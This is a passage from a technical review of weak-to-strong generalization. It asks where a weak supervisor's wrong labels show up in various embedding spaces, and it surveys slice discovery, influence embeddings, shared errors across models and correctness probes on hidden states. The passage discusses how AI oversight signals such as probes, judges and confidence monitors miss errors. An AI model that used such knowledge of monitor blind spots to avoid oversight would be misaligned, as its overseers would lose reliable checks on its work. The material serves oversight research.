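| 100% | 0.325 | 50 of 50 |
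| 50% | 0.129 | 36 of 50 |
| 30% | 0.074 | 5 of 50 |
| 1% | 0.002 | not tried |

The last column records whether the classifier made more mistakes on the slices, not whether its features single them out. When only 30% of the labels are wrong, a classifier that recognises the group should still label it correctly. Leaving a group out of training never created a slice, because the classifier handled the unfamiliar combination of features correctly.

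Eyuboglu and colleagues' noisy-label slices provide a rough test. At most 30% of the labels in these slices were wrong, so the classifiers gained much less from recognising the group, and their own features did poorly. This is consistent with own features having won on SpotCheck because all the labels in a slice were wrong, but the two experiments differ in many other ways. A proper test, which neither team ran, would raise the share of wrong labels from 30% to 100% on the same photographs and run Domino in both spaces at each level.

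Wrong training labels can't explain GEORGE's results, since nobody deliberately mislabelled those datasets. A slice can also show up in a classifier's own space without wrong labels. Plumb and colleagues mapped the features of classifiers trained normally on real photographs, one true class at a time, and looked for slices that earlier research had reported. For example, an ImageNet classifier had been reported to recognise a tench, a freshwater fish, by the hands of the person holding it. The map showed that the classifier was less confident when no one was holding the tench, but that the drop came from tench underwater, and the classifier had no trouble with tench in a net. Many of the slices formed small clusters or odd shapes that a standard algorithm would probably miss, so a person looking at the map had an advantage over the methods in the table above.

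Much of the own-feature advantage probably comes from the wrong labels on SpotCheck, and from task-specific detail on digits and lesions. Unfamiliar data probably added to the advantage in both cases.

### A wrong rule or a missing feature

These results suggest a distinction between two kinds of supervisor error, though none of the experiments tested it directly for weak labels. If the supervisor has learned a *wrong rule*, its features distinguish the affected inputs but its last layer mislabels them. If it has a *missing feature*, its embedding places the affected inputs among others that it labels correctly.

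Suppose the annotators labelling a review classifier's training data marked every review that mentions a refund as negative, even if the customer was delighted. To reproduce those labels, the classifier has to detect mentions of refunds. Its own embedding space is then likely to group those reviews together, and checking that region against a gold set would reveal many wrong labels.

Now suppose the same people took every sarcastic review literally. These labels are just as systematic, but the classifier can reproduce them by checking only whether the wording is positive. It doesn't need to detect sarcasm, so sarcastic reviews may end up scattered among sincere ones. Consistently wrong training labels therefore make a supervisor recognise a group only if no simpler rule gives the same labels. No simpler rule reproduces SpotCheck's labels, so the supervisor has to recognise the slice. But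 a simpler rule may often reproduce people's labelling mistakes, since people also make mistakes by following a rule that is too simple.

When the supervisor's errors come from a wrong rule, its own embedding space has the advantage because it must represent whatever the rule depends on, which an independent encoder might not. If the errors come from a feature the supervisor lacks, the advantage goes to the space of a model that has that feature. Shortcuts, such as identifying a bird from the background of the photograph, fall between these cases because the supervisor's space may represent the feature that would correct the mistake, but only weakly.

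The weak supervisors in Burns and colleagues' experiments learned from correct labels and made mistakes largely because they were small models, so missing features seem the more likely problem. A supervisor trained on flawed human labels could plausibly make both kinds of error.

*CB-SLICE* describes concept bottleneck models trained to add two handwritten digits between 0 and 3, with the digits themselves as concepts. In training, 90% of the pairs of 1s were red. When a pair of 1s wasn't red, the models named both digits correctly but always got the sum wrong. The non-red pairs lie together in the space of concept predictions, apart from the red ones, so a few gold labels would expose the wrong rule.

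In the other case, a model misread the second 3 in a pair of 3s as a 2 and gave the sum as 5. Its concept predictions group this picture with real pairs of 3 and 2, for which 5 is the right answer. Separating them would require an earlier layer or another model.

### Influence embeddings

Influence embeddings, like activations, can provide information about a classifier's mistakes. In a comparison that used only some of SpotCheck's features, Wang and colleagues' InfEmbed, which uses influence embeddings, had a discovery rate of 0.91, and PlaneSpot had 0.85. The reported uncertainty on InfEmbed's rate is 0.09, so its lead is not clear. InfEmbed also had a higher false discovery rate, at 0.15 compared with 0.07. Two other clustering algorithms gave discovery rates of 0.92 and 0.89, which suggests that the result depends more on the embedding than on the search rule.

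SpotCheck suits this method well because the mistakes in a slice come from the mislabelled training pictures that belong to it, and influence embeddings represent the connection between training pictures and mistakes.

Wang and colleagues argue that inputs belong in the same slice if the classifier is "wrong for the same reason", and that reason may not be visible in the inputs. In one experiment, they trained a classifier to sort X-rays into five groups by bone age. They added a mark, such as a stripe, to every training image in the mid-puberty group but to none of the test images, and the classifier then failed on mid-puberty test images. InfEmbed found these failures, and about 80% of the training images that contributed most to them had the mark. An external encoder could at best have grouped the mid-puberty test images by appearance. It could not have linked them to the mark, because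 none of them had it.

Wang and colleagues also tested a BERT classifier that sorts news stories into four topics and made 475 mistakes on 7,600 stories. Nine of InfEmbed's groups, with 452 stories in total, contained about 92% of these mistakes. The classifier got only 3% of the stories in those groups right. One group had 45 business stories, many mentioning a country, and the classifier had labelled them all "world". Another had 139 stories about technology companies. Most had the reference label "science/technology", but the classifier had labelled most of the group "business". They suspect that the reference labels in this group are wrong.

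Influence embeddings can reach such high coverage because they include the true label. Without that label, a method would have to distinguish the 45 business stories from genuine world news, which also mentions countries and also gets the label "world". Computing influence embeddings also requires the supervisor's weights and training data, which an outside user may not have.

### Concept predictions

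CB-SLICE, which clusters mistakes by concept predictions, worked best on the digit sums. Its precision-at-10 was 0.95 or 1.00, depending on how the model was trained, compared with 0.44 or 0.41 for Domino with CLIP. The difference was smaller on photographs of cats and dogs, where CB-SLICE scored 0.82 or 0.91 and Domino with CLIP scored 0.70 or 0.86.

*CB-SLICE* also reports what share of each discovered group belongs to the matching slice, which matters more than the top ten inputs for flagging wrong labels. For Domino on an ordinary Waterbirds classifier, more than half of the top ten inputs were in the slice, but only 5% of the whole group was. On the two concept bottleneck models, 70% and 76% of the inputs in CB-SLICE's groups belonged to the matching slice, compared with 17% and 24% for Domino's.

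Much of this purity comes from looking only at mistakes. For one of the two Waterbirds models, the published accuracies imply that landbirds on water make up about 24% of mistakes and waterbirds on land about 20%, compared with 4% and 1% of all images. In an unlabelled pool, nobody knows which inputs are mistakes, so CB-SLICE's clusters, which describe only mistakes, would also include correctly labelled inputs.

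Concept training didn't consistently make a model's own features easier for other methods to search. GEORGE's score on cats and dogs rose from 0.64 with an ordinary classifier to 0.83 and 0.84 with concept bottleneck models, but on Waterbirds it fell from 0.34 to 0.22 and 0.18.

The paper argues that auxiliary models may give a false account of a classifier's mistakes and add their own biases, because they play no part in its decisions. For landbirds misclassified as waterbirds, CLIP-based descriptions pointed to the watery background. Yet the classifiers labelled about 80% of landbirds on water correctly, so the background alone can't have caused the mistakes. CB-SLICE traced one group of these mistakes to the classifier wrongly predicting that the birds were medium-sized. About 94% of birds annotated as medium-sized are waterbirds.

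This is a stronger objection to using CLIP to explain errors than to using it to find them, because an encoder can locate wrong labels through any property that correlates with them, even one that doesn't cause the errors. But an encoder that captures only part of the cause can also flag many correct labels. In this example, flagging every landbird on water would include about four correct labels for each wrong one. Adding the model's own prediction of size could narrow the flagged region, but training such a model requires concept labels.

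## Does the stronger student's embedding space show the supervisor's errors?

If a supervisor makes mistakes because it lacks a feature, finding those mistakes requires a model that has the feature. Similarly, BiT's features picked out blond men better than a hair-colour classifier's did. The strong student is an obvious candidate because it is more capable than the supervisor and has to process the pool anyway.

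There is good theoretical reason to think the student's embeddings contain information about the supervisor's errors, at least before the student trains on weak labels. It is less clear whether the errors form regions that one could find with a few hundred gold labels. None of the studies below clusters a supervisor's errors in a student's embedding space, so the evidence is indirect.

### What the student can learn and the supervisor cannot

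Xue and colleagues divide each model's embedding into two parts. The *principal representation* consists of the directions in which a sample of inputs reliably represents the whole population, usually those with the most variance. The other directions can help a model memorise its training data, but what it learns through them doesn't carry over to new inputs.

For a pool of $n$ inputs, let $K$ be the $n \times n$ matrix of inner products between the inputs' principal representations. Each model then has a matrix

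$$P = \tfrac{1}{n}K\left(\tfrac{1}{n}K + cI\right)^{-1}$$

where $c$ is the strength of regularization, the pressure during training to keep the weights small. Multiplying a list of $n$ labels by $P$ gives the part of the labels that the model can reproduce from its principal representation. If a pattern of labels lies along an eigenvector of $K/n$ with eigenvalue $\lambda$, the model keeps a share $\lambda/(\lambda + c)$ of it. That is nearly all of a pattern that the embedding represents strongly, and almost none of one that it represents faintly.

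Let $P_w$ be the supervisor's matrix, $P_s$ the student's, and $y$ the list of true labels. Then $(I - P_w)y$ is what the supervisor can't learn, and $P_s(I - P_w)y$ is the part of this that the student can. The main theorem compares a student trained on weak labels with the same student trained on correct ones. For large samples, the average squared difference between their predictions is approximately

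$$\tfrac{1}{n}\lVert P_s(I - P_w)\,y \rVert^2$$

Suppose the true sentiment score of a review is the sum of three unrelated patterns. Positive wording accounts for 70% of the score's variance, sarcasm for 20%, and references that neither model represents for 10%. The supervisor's embedding represents only wording, while the student's also represents sarcasm. If regularization is negligible and the total variance is 1, the supervisor's squared error is 0.3. A student trained on correct labels would have an error of 0.1. But the weak labels contain only the wording pattern, which the student can reproduce exactly, so a student trained on them also has an error of 0.3. The difference of 0.2 is the variance of the sarcasm pattern, which $P_s(I - P_w)$ picks out.

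In this example, the student's answers don't help find the supervisor's errors because they are identical to the supervisor's answers. But the student's embedding still represents sarcasm, which accounts for two thirds of the supervisor's squared error. A large value of $P_s(I - P_w)y$ is bad for training on weak labels but good for searching the student's space for errors, because the student's features can then express more of what the supervisor got wrong.

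Xue and colleagues tested a version that needs no labels, the norm $\lVert P_s(I - P_w) \rVert$, which is the largest effect the matrix could have on any set of labels. In each experiment, they kept the student fixed, varied the supervisor, and checked whether a larger norm went with a larger student error.

| Task | Student | Supervisors | Training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Properties of molecules | MolBERT | 150 small transformers | last layer only |
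| Moral judgements in text | NV-Embed-v2 | 22 embedding models | last layer only |
| Science questions, reviews, reading comprehension | Qwen-7B | 28 smaller language models | whole model |

The rank correlation was strong in all three experiments. The result reported for the last experiment is the best one found after tuning the settings for each dataset, but even the worst settings gave a correlation of about 0.6. Among the smaller supervisors in that experiment, the size of the model's activations predicted the student's error poorly, while the norm still predicted it well.

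These results support the theory's account of which supervisors make good teachers, but they don't show where a supervisor's labels are wrong. The norm is a single number for a pair of models, and it would be the same whether the supervisor's errors were concentrated in one region of the student's embedding space or spread throughout it.

### Errors without clusters

Another example from Xue and colleagues allows an exact comparison of the two spaces. The label $y$ is drawn from a standard normal distribution. The supervisor has one useful feature, $q = \sqrt{0.6}\,y + \sqrt{0.4}\,z$, where $z$ is independent noise. The student's useful feature is $y$ itself.

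The supervisor's best prediction is $\sqrt{0.6}\,q$, or about $0.6y + 0.49z$. Its error is $0.4y - 0.49z$, so its mean squared error is $0.16 + 0.24 = 0.40$. A student trained on these labels can't represent $z$, so it learns to predict $0.6y$, and its mean squared error is 0.16.

The example was meant to explain why the student does better, but we can also use it to work out where the supervisor's errors would appear in each space.

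| What one can observe | Supervisor's expected squared error |
|---|---|
| the supervisor's feature $q$ | 0.40 everywhere |
| the student's feature $y$ | 0.24 at $y = 0$, rising to 0.88 at $y = \pm 2$ |
| the student's feature and the weak label | known exactly |

The student's embedding space shows the supervisor's errors better than the supervisor's own space, which doesn't show where the labels are wrong because the error is equally large at every value of $q$. The student's features can express the errors, but its inputs form one continuous cloud in which errors grow gradually towards both ends, so there is no separate cluster of errors for a slice discovery method to find.

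The last row is possible because the student's feature gives the true label, and subtracting the weak label from it gives the error. In a real embedding with thousands of dimensions, someone would first have to learn to read the true label from the embedding. With 200 gold labels, that may be as hard as training the student on them and ignoring the supervisor.

Part of the error is visible without any gold labels. Mulgund and Pabbaraju (2025), in *Relating Misfit to Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization Beyond the Squared Loss*, extend an earlier theorem about the disagreement between student and supervisor. If the student's features can express the true labels, and the student chooses the best fit to the weak labels from a convex set of functions, then

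$$\text{student's error} \;\leq\; \text{supervisor's error} - \text{disagreement}$$

where all three are averages over the population. The earlier theorem covered squared error. Mulgund and Pabbaraju prove a version for classification, but it requires a training loss that reverses the usual roles of student and supervisor. In the example above, the disagreement is the $0.49z$ that the student drops. It has an average square of 0.24, exactly the difference between 0.40 and 0.16. Comparing the student's predictions with the weak labels would therefore expose the errors due to $z$, while the errors that the student copied would stay hidden.

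This comparison has to use inputs the student hasn't trained on. Xue and colleagues show that a student with many low-variance directions can fit the weak labels almost perfectly on its training inputs and still have an error of only 0.16 on new ones. Such a student would hardly ever disagree with the supervisor on the training inputs. One could train the student on half the pool, compare its predictions with the weak labels on the other half, and then swap the halves.

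A student that outperforms its supervisor doesn't necessarily have better features. *On the Mechanisms of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Moniri and Hassani, 2025) includes a setting where the student and supervisor fit linear functions to the same features. The student can still outperform the supervisor if the supervisor used too little regularization and fitted noise in its training labels. So a high performance gap recovered (PGR) is weak evidence that the student's embedding space separates the supervisor's wrong labels from its correct ones.

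Errors that the student's features can't express may not matter when the student fits a linear function on fixed features, because such a student filters them out. A supervisor's accuracy is therefore an imperfect guide to how useful it is to the student. When Li and Cai simulated supervisors with structured errors, the rank correlation between accuracy and usefulness was 0.34, compared with 0.70 when the errors had no particular direction.

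This is a good argument for searching the student's space if the only goal is to train that student, because the errors that don't show up there harm it least. The argument is weaker if someone wants correct labels for another purpose, or if training changes the student's features. Li and Cai's results don't cover that kind of training, and all their experiments are synthetic.

### Students that copy their supervisors

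The student's usefulness also depends on whether it learns the supervisor's mistakes. Burns and colleagues studied this in 2023 with science questions and the activations of a mid-sized model from the GPT-4 family. The supervisors were linear probes that could use only the first $k$ activations, and the student was a probe that could use all of them. The supervisors trained on 10,000 questions with correct labels, then labelled another 13,000 for the student.

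The student could express everything its supervisor could but was little more accurate. It agreed with the supervisor much more often than the supervisor was right, so it was copying errors. When Burns and colleagues instead trained the student on correct labels, randomly flipping enough of them to match the supervisor's error rate, it became much more accurate than its labels. In a third test, they added random flips to the labels of a supervisor that used 300 activations. The student removed most of the added noise, but its accuracy ended up close to the supervisor's before the flips.

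Xue and colleagues' theory explains this pattern. The supervisor's predictions lie in the student's principal representation, so the student learns them, errors included. Random label flips lie mostly outside that representation. In the probes, as in the sarcasm example, the student's features include all of the supervisor's. Copying the supervisor's errors changed only the student's answers. The student's activations were frozen, so they still contained the features that the supervisor couldn't use.

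Copying was less of a problem when Burns and colleagues fine-tuned whole language models. Students still agreed with their supervisors more often than the supervisors were right, but larger students copied fewer errors than smaller ones. To test what happens when copying is easy, the researchers put the weak label into every prompt as the user's opinion. The average PGR dropped from about 0.2 to 0.002. An extra training term that rewards confident disagreement raised the PGR to about 0.8 on the original tasks, but to only 0.046 with the labels in the prompts. A future model that can predict human judgements well might copy them just as readily.

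### Before and after training on weak labels

Fine-tuning on weak labels changes the student's features, so there are at least two student embedding spaces to choose from, one from before fine-tuning and one from after. Burns and colleagues compared how well each represents the truth by training linear probes with gold labels on the final activations and averaging the accuracy over several language tasks.

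| Student | How it uses gold labels | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Original pretrained model | linear probe | 72% |
| Fine-tuned on weak labels | linear probe | 78% |
| Fine-tuned on gold labels | throughout | 82% |

Training on weak labels made the true labels easier to read from the activations, even though many of the weak labels were wrong. This favours the embedding space after weak-label training, but the probes were trained on far more gold labels than a small gold set would contain, and their accuracy doesn't show whether the supervisor's errors lie close together.

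Training could also hide the errors, because the loss falls when the student separates inputs by weak label. In the bird example, the weak labels record only the background, so training would tend to exaggerate the difference between land and water but not the difference between species. If training reached complete neural collapse, the student's space would show the errors no better than the supervisor's.

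The best choice may be a checkpoint from early in training. When the student was much stronger than the supervisor, Burns and colleagues often saw its accuracy rise and then fall during the first pass through the data. On language tasks, stopping at the best point would have raised PGR by 15 points compared with the end of training. An early checkpoint might have learned the task but few of the supervisor's errors, though no one in these studies searched the embeddings of different checkpoints for errors.

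It is also unclear which layer's embeddings to use. For Qwen-7B, Xue and colleagues predicted the student's error less accurately from last-layer embeddings than from activations across the whole model. They suspect that fine-tuning has complex effects across layers. This is a reason to try other layers, although they predicted average performance, not where the errors were.

If the student's features are frozen, they are the same before and after training, so it doesn't matter when they are examined. In a smaller experiment, Burns and colleagues used AlexNet, an old image classifier with 56.6% accuracy on ImageNet, to label photographs, then trained linear classifiers on those labels using frozen features from DINO models, which learn from images without any labels. The student with the better DINO model reached 64.2% accuracy, compared with 74.9% when trained on correct labels. The experiment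 measured only accuracy, but the same setup would be convenient for comparing how well the embedding spaces of AlexNet, DINO and CLIP reveal AlexNet's errors.

Moniri and Hassani object that most theories of weak-to-strong training, including Xue and colleagues', assume frozen features. They analyse two-layer networks whose first layer also learns. In their model, a pretrained student can learn an easy, task-specific feature from its supervisor while keeping a harder feature from pretraining that the supervisor can't learn. Training on weak labels therefore doesn't have to erase the features that would reveal the supervisor's errors. But the result covers only one training step on the first layer, and many more steps on wrong labels could have a different effect.

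### Shared blind spots

The student's embedding space can't reveal a supervisor's error if both models lack the relevant feature. In the sarcasm example, a third of the supervisor's squared error came from references that neither model had a feature for. How often this happens in practice depends on how similar the two models are.

Language models make the same mistakes more often than chance. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measures how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both are wrong. On one large leaderboard, every pair of models exceeded 0.127, the rate expected if models chose among the wrong answers at random. On another, 97.5% of pairs exceeded the random rate. More accurate models agreed more on their errors, especially when both were accurate.

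*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) finds the same trend with a similarity measure that removes the agreement expected from accuracy alone. Similarity was only slightly higher on harder questions, so difficulty doesn't explain much of the trend.

*Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) measures failure on the same question separately from agreement on a wrong answer. If there are several possible answers, two models can both be wrong and still disagree, which would reveal that there is an error. With two classes, as in most weak-to-strong experiments, two models that are both wrong always give the same answer.

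Despite the trend with capability, a much stronger student may not share most of its supervisor's errors. Shared errors increase most when both models are accurate, and a weak supervisor is by definition much less accurate than its student could be. Burns and colleagues also found that larger students copy fewer errors. The student's embedding space is probably most useful when the student is much stronger than the supervisor, and less useful when the supervisor is already good and its remaining errors are on examples that are hard for both models.

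All of this concerns the models' answers, but a model can represent something that it doesn't use in its answer. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) therefore compares answers with linear probes on the activations. In the study, 15 open-weight models with between 1.7 billion and 405 billion parameters judged true and false claims from five datasets. Both models in a pair accepted 13.3% of the false claims according to their answers, and 9.1% according to the probes. The rate was lower for probes because they were more accurate. Their errors were not more independent, since the correlation between two models' errors was 0.28 for probes and 0.25 for answers.

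If two models accept false claims at rates $p_1$ and $p_2$ and their errors have correlation $\rho$, the share of false claims that both accept is

$$p_1p_2 + \rho\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)\,p_2(1-p_2)}$$

Suppose the supervisor accepts 20% of false claims, a probe on the student accepts 10%, and the correlation between these errors is 0.28. Both then accept 5.4% of false claims. The probe shares 27% of the supervisor's errors, compared with 10% if the errors were independent, and disagrees with the other 73%. Most of the supervisor's errors would therefore be detectable, but the calculation assumes a good probe, and training one requires gold labels.

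Choosing a student from a different model family does little or nothing to reduce the share of false claims that both models accept. With one type of probe, the error correlation was 0.36 for pairs within a family and 0.26 for pairs from different families, but the share of false claims that both accepted only fell from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type, that share rose from 8.4% to 8.9%.

Activations can still reveal some errors that both models share. Gorbett and colleagues trained a detector to find false claims that both models accepted. Its AUC was 0.82 on familiar datasets but only 0.64 to 0.66 on new ones, which suggests that gold labels should come from the same pool as the weak labels. Activations from one model worked as well as activations from both, and an ordinary truth probe worked better than either. For shared errors, reading one space more accurately seems to matter more than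 combining two.

Even without gold labels, a consistency check can also prove that some shared errors exist. Gorbett and colleagues paired each claim with its opposite, such as "61 is less than 72" and "61 is greater than 72". A model that accepts both must be wrong about one. The check caught between 5% and 77% of the shared errors, depending on the type of probe. It misses every case where both models accept the false claim and reject the true one.

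### Filtering weak labels in the student's space

The closest existing work uses embeddings to choose which weak labels to train on. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization Through the Data-Centric Lens* (Shin, Cooper and Sala, 2024) starts from the idea that an input can contain an easy pattern, which both models can use, a hard pattern, which only the student can use, or both. The supervisor reliably labels inputs that contain the easy pattern. Inputs with both patterns are the most valuable because the student can also learn the hard pattern from them. The share of such inputs is the *overlap density*.

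The method first looks at the supervisor's confidence and classifies inputs with low confidence as containing only the hard pattern. It then scores every other input by its largest inner product with any of these hard inputs,

$$s_i = \max_{x_h \,\in\, \text{hard}} \lvert x_i^\top x_h \rvert$$

and treats those with high scores as containing both patterns. In the theory behind the method, the average inner product with a hard input is larger for inputs with both patterns than for inputs with only the easy one, and the difference equals the squared length of the average hard pattern. The supervisor's features don't include the hard pattern, so in its own space this difference would be zero. The second step therefore needs a space that represents the hard pattern, as the student's does.

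Shin and colleagues used a Qwen model with 0.5 billion parameters to supervise a Llama model with 8 billion on 19 datasets. The student's accuracy generally rose with the share of its training data that the method identified as containing both patterns. This suggests that the method finds useful data, but it doesn't search an embedding space for regions where the labels are wrong. The weak labels are least reliable on inputs with only the hard pattern, and the method identifies those inputs from the supervisor's confidence alone.

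The supervisor's confidence doesn't reveal errors like those on sarcastic reviews. The theory assumes that a hard input contains no easy pattern, which leaves the supervisor completely unsure. But a sarcastic review contains a misleading easy pattern, its positive wording, so the supervisor would be confident and wrong, and the method would treat the label as reliable. Burns and colleagues also had little success filtering labels by confidence. They kept only the 5% to 20% of labels in each class about which the supervisor was most confident. This helped when the labels were about 60% accurate, but no longer did at 70% to 80%.

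Another way to filter is to compare each weak label with its neighbours' labels in the student's space, as the Overlap Density method from Wen and colleagues' agents does. This catches wrong labels only when they are scattered among correct ones, whereas a gold set is best at finding errors that cluster together. For example, in a space that separates birds by both species and background, all 50 waterbirds on land lie together, and all have the weak label "landbird". The filter keeps them all because each label agrees with its neighbours', but a few gold labels from that cluster would show that they are wrong. Any contribution neighbour agreement made to Overlap Density's PGR of 0.75 came from removing scattered errors.

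The theory of how students correct errors also depends on this kind of scattering. Shin and colleagues prove that a student can correct wrong labels on hard inputs if enough of those inputs have correctly labelled neighbours that contain both patterns. A student that tends to give neighbouring inputs the same label will then spread the correct labels to the hard inputs. If a whole region is mislabelled, it has few correct labels nearby to spread. The student is therefore least likely to correct errors by itself when they form dense regions in its embedding space, and gold labels would help most in those regions.

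## Do a language model's hidden states mark its errors better than another model's?

Most experiments that compare embedding spaces use image classifiers, but weak supervisors are now often language models that answer questions, grade work or compare texts. Gorbett and colleagues note that such models already grade benchmarks, filter training data and supply reward signals. These models' mistakes can be highly systematic. In *FailureScope*, Saban (2026) compared a language-model judge's verdicts on attacks against AI agents with the results of running those attacks. For one class of attack, the judged and actual success rates differed by 73 to 100 percentage points.

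A language model's hidden states (its activations at each layer as it processes a text) carry information about its errors, but another model's hidden states usually carry about as much. The main exception is factual questions that one model gets right and the other gets wrong, where a model's own states have a small advantage. These results come from trained probes, and there is much less evidence on whether the errors cluster in the hidden states.

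### Correctness probes

A correctness probe is a small classifier that predicts from hidden states whether a model's answer is right. To train one, researchers have the model answer questions with known answers, record a hidden state for each question, and mark each answer right or wrong. Cencerrado, Hawthorne and colleagues (2025), in *No Answer Needed*, use a very simple version that needs only the average hidden state for right answers, $\mu_{\text{right}}$, and for wrong answers, $\mu_{\text{wrong}}$. A new input with hidden state $h$ gets the score

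$$\text{score}(h) = \frac{(h - \mu)\cdot w}{\lVert w \rVert}, \qquad w = \mu_{\text{right}} - \mu_{\text{wrong}}$$

where $\mu$ is the midpoint between the two averages. A low score suggests a wrong answer.

A probe can succeed even when the errors don't form a cluster, because it uses labels to learn which direction separates right answers from wrong ones. Suppose the probe's scores for right and wrong answers follow two normal distributions with equal spread, whose centres are $d$ standard deviations apart. The probe's AUC is then $\Phi(d/\sqrt{2})$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution, so an AUC of 0.80 corresponds to $d = 1.19$. Two such distributions merge into a single hump whenever $d$ is at most 2, which corresponds to an AUC of 0.92. Below that, even a plot of the probe's scores shows no separate group of errors.

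Such a probe can still flag wrong labels, though the inputs it flags may have nothing recognisable in common. If 10% of the weak labels are wrong and the AUC is 0.80, the lowest-scoring tenth of the pool has an error rate of 38%, compared with 7% for the rest.

### What a model's own hidden states reveal

Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, gave a language model with 52 billion parameters an extra output that estimates, before the model answers a question, the probability that it will answer correctly. After they trained the model on trivia questions, its estimates had an AUC of 0.864 on new ones. They fine-tuned the whole model, so the result doesn't show how much of this information its hidden states contained before fine-tuning.

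Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, trained linear probes on models' hidden states without changing the models. They found that how well a probe worked depended heavily on which token (a word or part of a word) it read. The table gives the AUC for one of their four models, Mistral-7b-instruct. The pronoun task is WinoBias, which tests for gender stereotypes.

| Source of the prediction | Trivia | Pronouns | Maths |
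|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest output score among the answer's tokens | 0.75 | 0.53 | 0.71 |
| Probe at the end of the question | 0.76 | 0.82 | 0.72 |
| Probe at the answer itself | 0.85 | 0.92 | 0.92 |

The best place to read a hidden state to detect an error is at the answer, such as "Hartford" in "The capital of Connecticut is Hartford, an iconic city". For a weak supervisor, that is the position of the weak label. The hidden state there reflects both the input and the label, while the state at the end of the question can reflect only how likely the model is to answer correctly.

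In *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* (2026), a probe on the model's hidden state at the last token of a programming task predicts whether the model's code will pass its tests, with an AUC of 0.881. Prompt length alone gives 0.657, so part of the signal may be the difficulty of the task. There is stronger reason for caution in *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026), where simple surface features predicted correctness across different questions about as well as hidden states did. The hidden states still helped distinguish between two answers to the same question.

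Probes often fail when the task changes. A model that Kadavath and colleagues trained on trivia had an AUC of 0.928 on arithmetic, but only 0.687 on writing Python functions, 0.624 on GSM8K (a set of maths word problems) and 0.606 on guessing the last word of a passage. Training on all of these tasks except GSM8K raised the AUC to 0.853 on guessing the last word and 0.752 on GSM8K. Orgad and colleagues moved probes between ten datasets and found that the probes rarely did better than the model's output scores, except between tasks that need similar skills, such as recalling facts.

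*Architecture Determines Observability of Transformers* (2026) reports a more favorable result. A probe trained on Wikipedia text flagged 20% of the answers in three question-answering tasks. In seven of nine combinations of model and task, the probe caught between 10.9% and 13.4% of all errors that a monitor of the model's confidence had missed, measured as a share of the total errors. But if the monitor caught 40% of the errors, flagging 20% of the answers at random would catch a fifth of the other 60%, or 12% of the total.

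The errors that matter most for weak labels, those a model makes consistently, may also be the hardest for a probe to recognise. Orgad and colleagues sampled 30 answers to each trivia question and sorted the questions by the pattern of answers. Their probes identified questions that produced many different answers with an AUC of 0.84 to 0.90, depending on the model, but the AUC was only 0.59 to 0.67 for questions where the model kept giving the same wrong answer. These probes had to separate one pattern from all the others, which is harder than separating right from wrong, so the figures don't directly measure how many consistent errors a correctness probe would miss.

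Cencerrado and colleagues' probe has a similar weakness, because its score seems to measure familiarity or confidence. Questions to which a model replied "I don't know" had the lowest scores. Among Mistral 7B's correct answers about birth years, those for Charles Darwin and Albert Einstein scored highest, but one of its highest-scoring wrong answers put A. A. Milne's birth ten years too late. If a supervisor confidently mislabels sarcastic reviews, such a probe could give those labels high scores too, unless the gold set contained enough sarcastic reviews to change the probe's direction.

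### Privileged access

A model has privileged access to its errors if its hidden states contain information about them that no other model's hidden states contain. If the supervisor lacks such access, a researcher could look for its errors in any good model's hidden states.

In an early test, Kadavath and colleagues took two 12-billion-parameter models, A and B, with the same architecture but different pretraining data, and fine-tuned each to predict its own success on trivia questions and the other's. B predicted B's success slightly better than A did (AUC 0.872 versus 0.846), but the two models predicted A's success equally well (0.863 each).

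Cencerrado and colleagues compared their probe with a classifier trained on OpenAI's general-purpose text embeddings of the questions. Both were trained on trivia questions to predict whether each of six language models answered correctly. The table shows the AUC averaged over the six models.

| Test questions | Model's own hidden states | OpenAI text embeddings |
|---|---|---|
| Trivia | 0.78 | 0.81 |
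| Birth years of notable people | 0.75 | 0.66 |
| Countries of cities | 0.84 | 0.68 |
| Olympic medals | 0.66 | 0.61 |
| Simple sums | 0.83 | 0.44 |
| Maths word problems (GSM8K) | 0.56 | 0.57 |

On new trivia questions, the text embeddings did better for five of the six models, all but the largest, Llama 3.3 70B. On most other subjects, the models' own hidden states did better, and Cencerrado and colleagues conclude that these states contain a signal about competence that the question's text lacks.

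The comparison changes the classifier as well as the embedding. The probe on the hidden states used only a difference of averages, while the classifier on the text embeddings was a logistic regression, which fits its training data more closely. That could explain both why it won on trivia and why it transferred less well. The trivia row is the most relevant to weak labels, because the gold set comes from the same pool as the labels to be checked. But the classifiers in that row were trained on tens of thousands of questions. The probe on the hidden states worked well with as few as 160 and matched its full performance with 2,560. The trivia result doesn't show how well the text embeddings would do with 160, so the ranking could be different for a small gold set.

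Xiao, Patil and colleagues (2025), in *Generalized Correctness Models*, found no privileged access in larger models. They fine-tuned Llama3-70B and Qwen2.5-72B to predict, from the question alone, whether Llama would answer MMLU exam questions correctly. Llama's predictions were 77.6% accurate and Qwen's were 78.2%. This is a weak test. Llama answers 78.3% of the questions correctly, so always predicting success would have been about as accurate.

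Their other results are more convincing. When the predictors were also given the answers, Qwen judged Llama's answers better than Llama did. Xiao and colleagues attribute this to Qwen's greater knowledge of the subjects, since it scores 83.5% on MMLU. They also trained Qwen3-8B on the records of eight models, including its own. It then predicted its own correctness with an AUC of 0.867, compared with 0.835 when trained only on its own record. It predicted the correctness of Phi-3-mini, whose record was not in the training data, with an AUC of 0.876, compared with 0.853 for a predictor trained specifically on Phi-3-mini.

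One could therefore train a good predictor of a supervisor's errors on other models' answers to public benchmarks, where correct answers are plentiful, and use the gold set only to adjust it. Xiao and colleagues similarly applied a predictor trained on MMLU to trivia. It ranked answers as well as a predictor trained on trivia, but its probabilities were badly off until they recalibrated it with 5% of the new dataset. This approach relies on errors that models share, so it is least likely to help with errors peculiar to the supervisor.

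### Where two models disagree

Shared errors also complicate the comparison. If two models succeed on mostly the same questions, a probe that detects whether the second will succeed also predicts whether the first will. In *Masked by Consensus*, Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) tried to separate predicting one model's success from predicting the other's. They used the same kind of linear probe on every source of hidden states, which makes their comparison fairer than Cencerrado and colleagues'.

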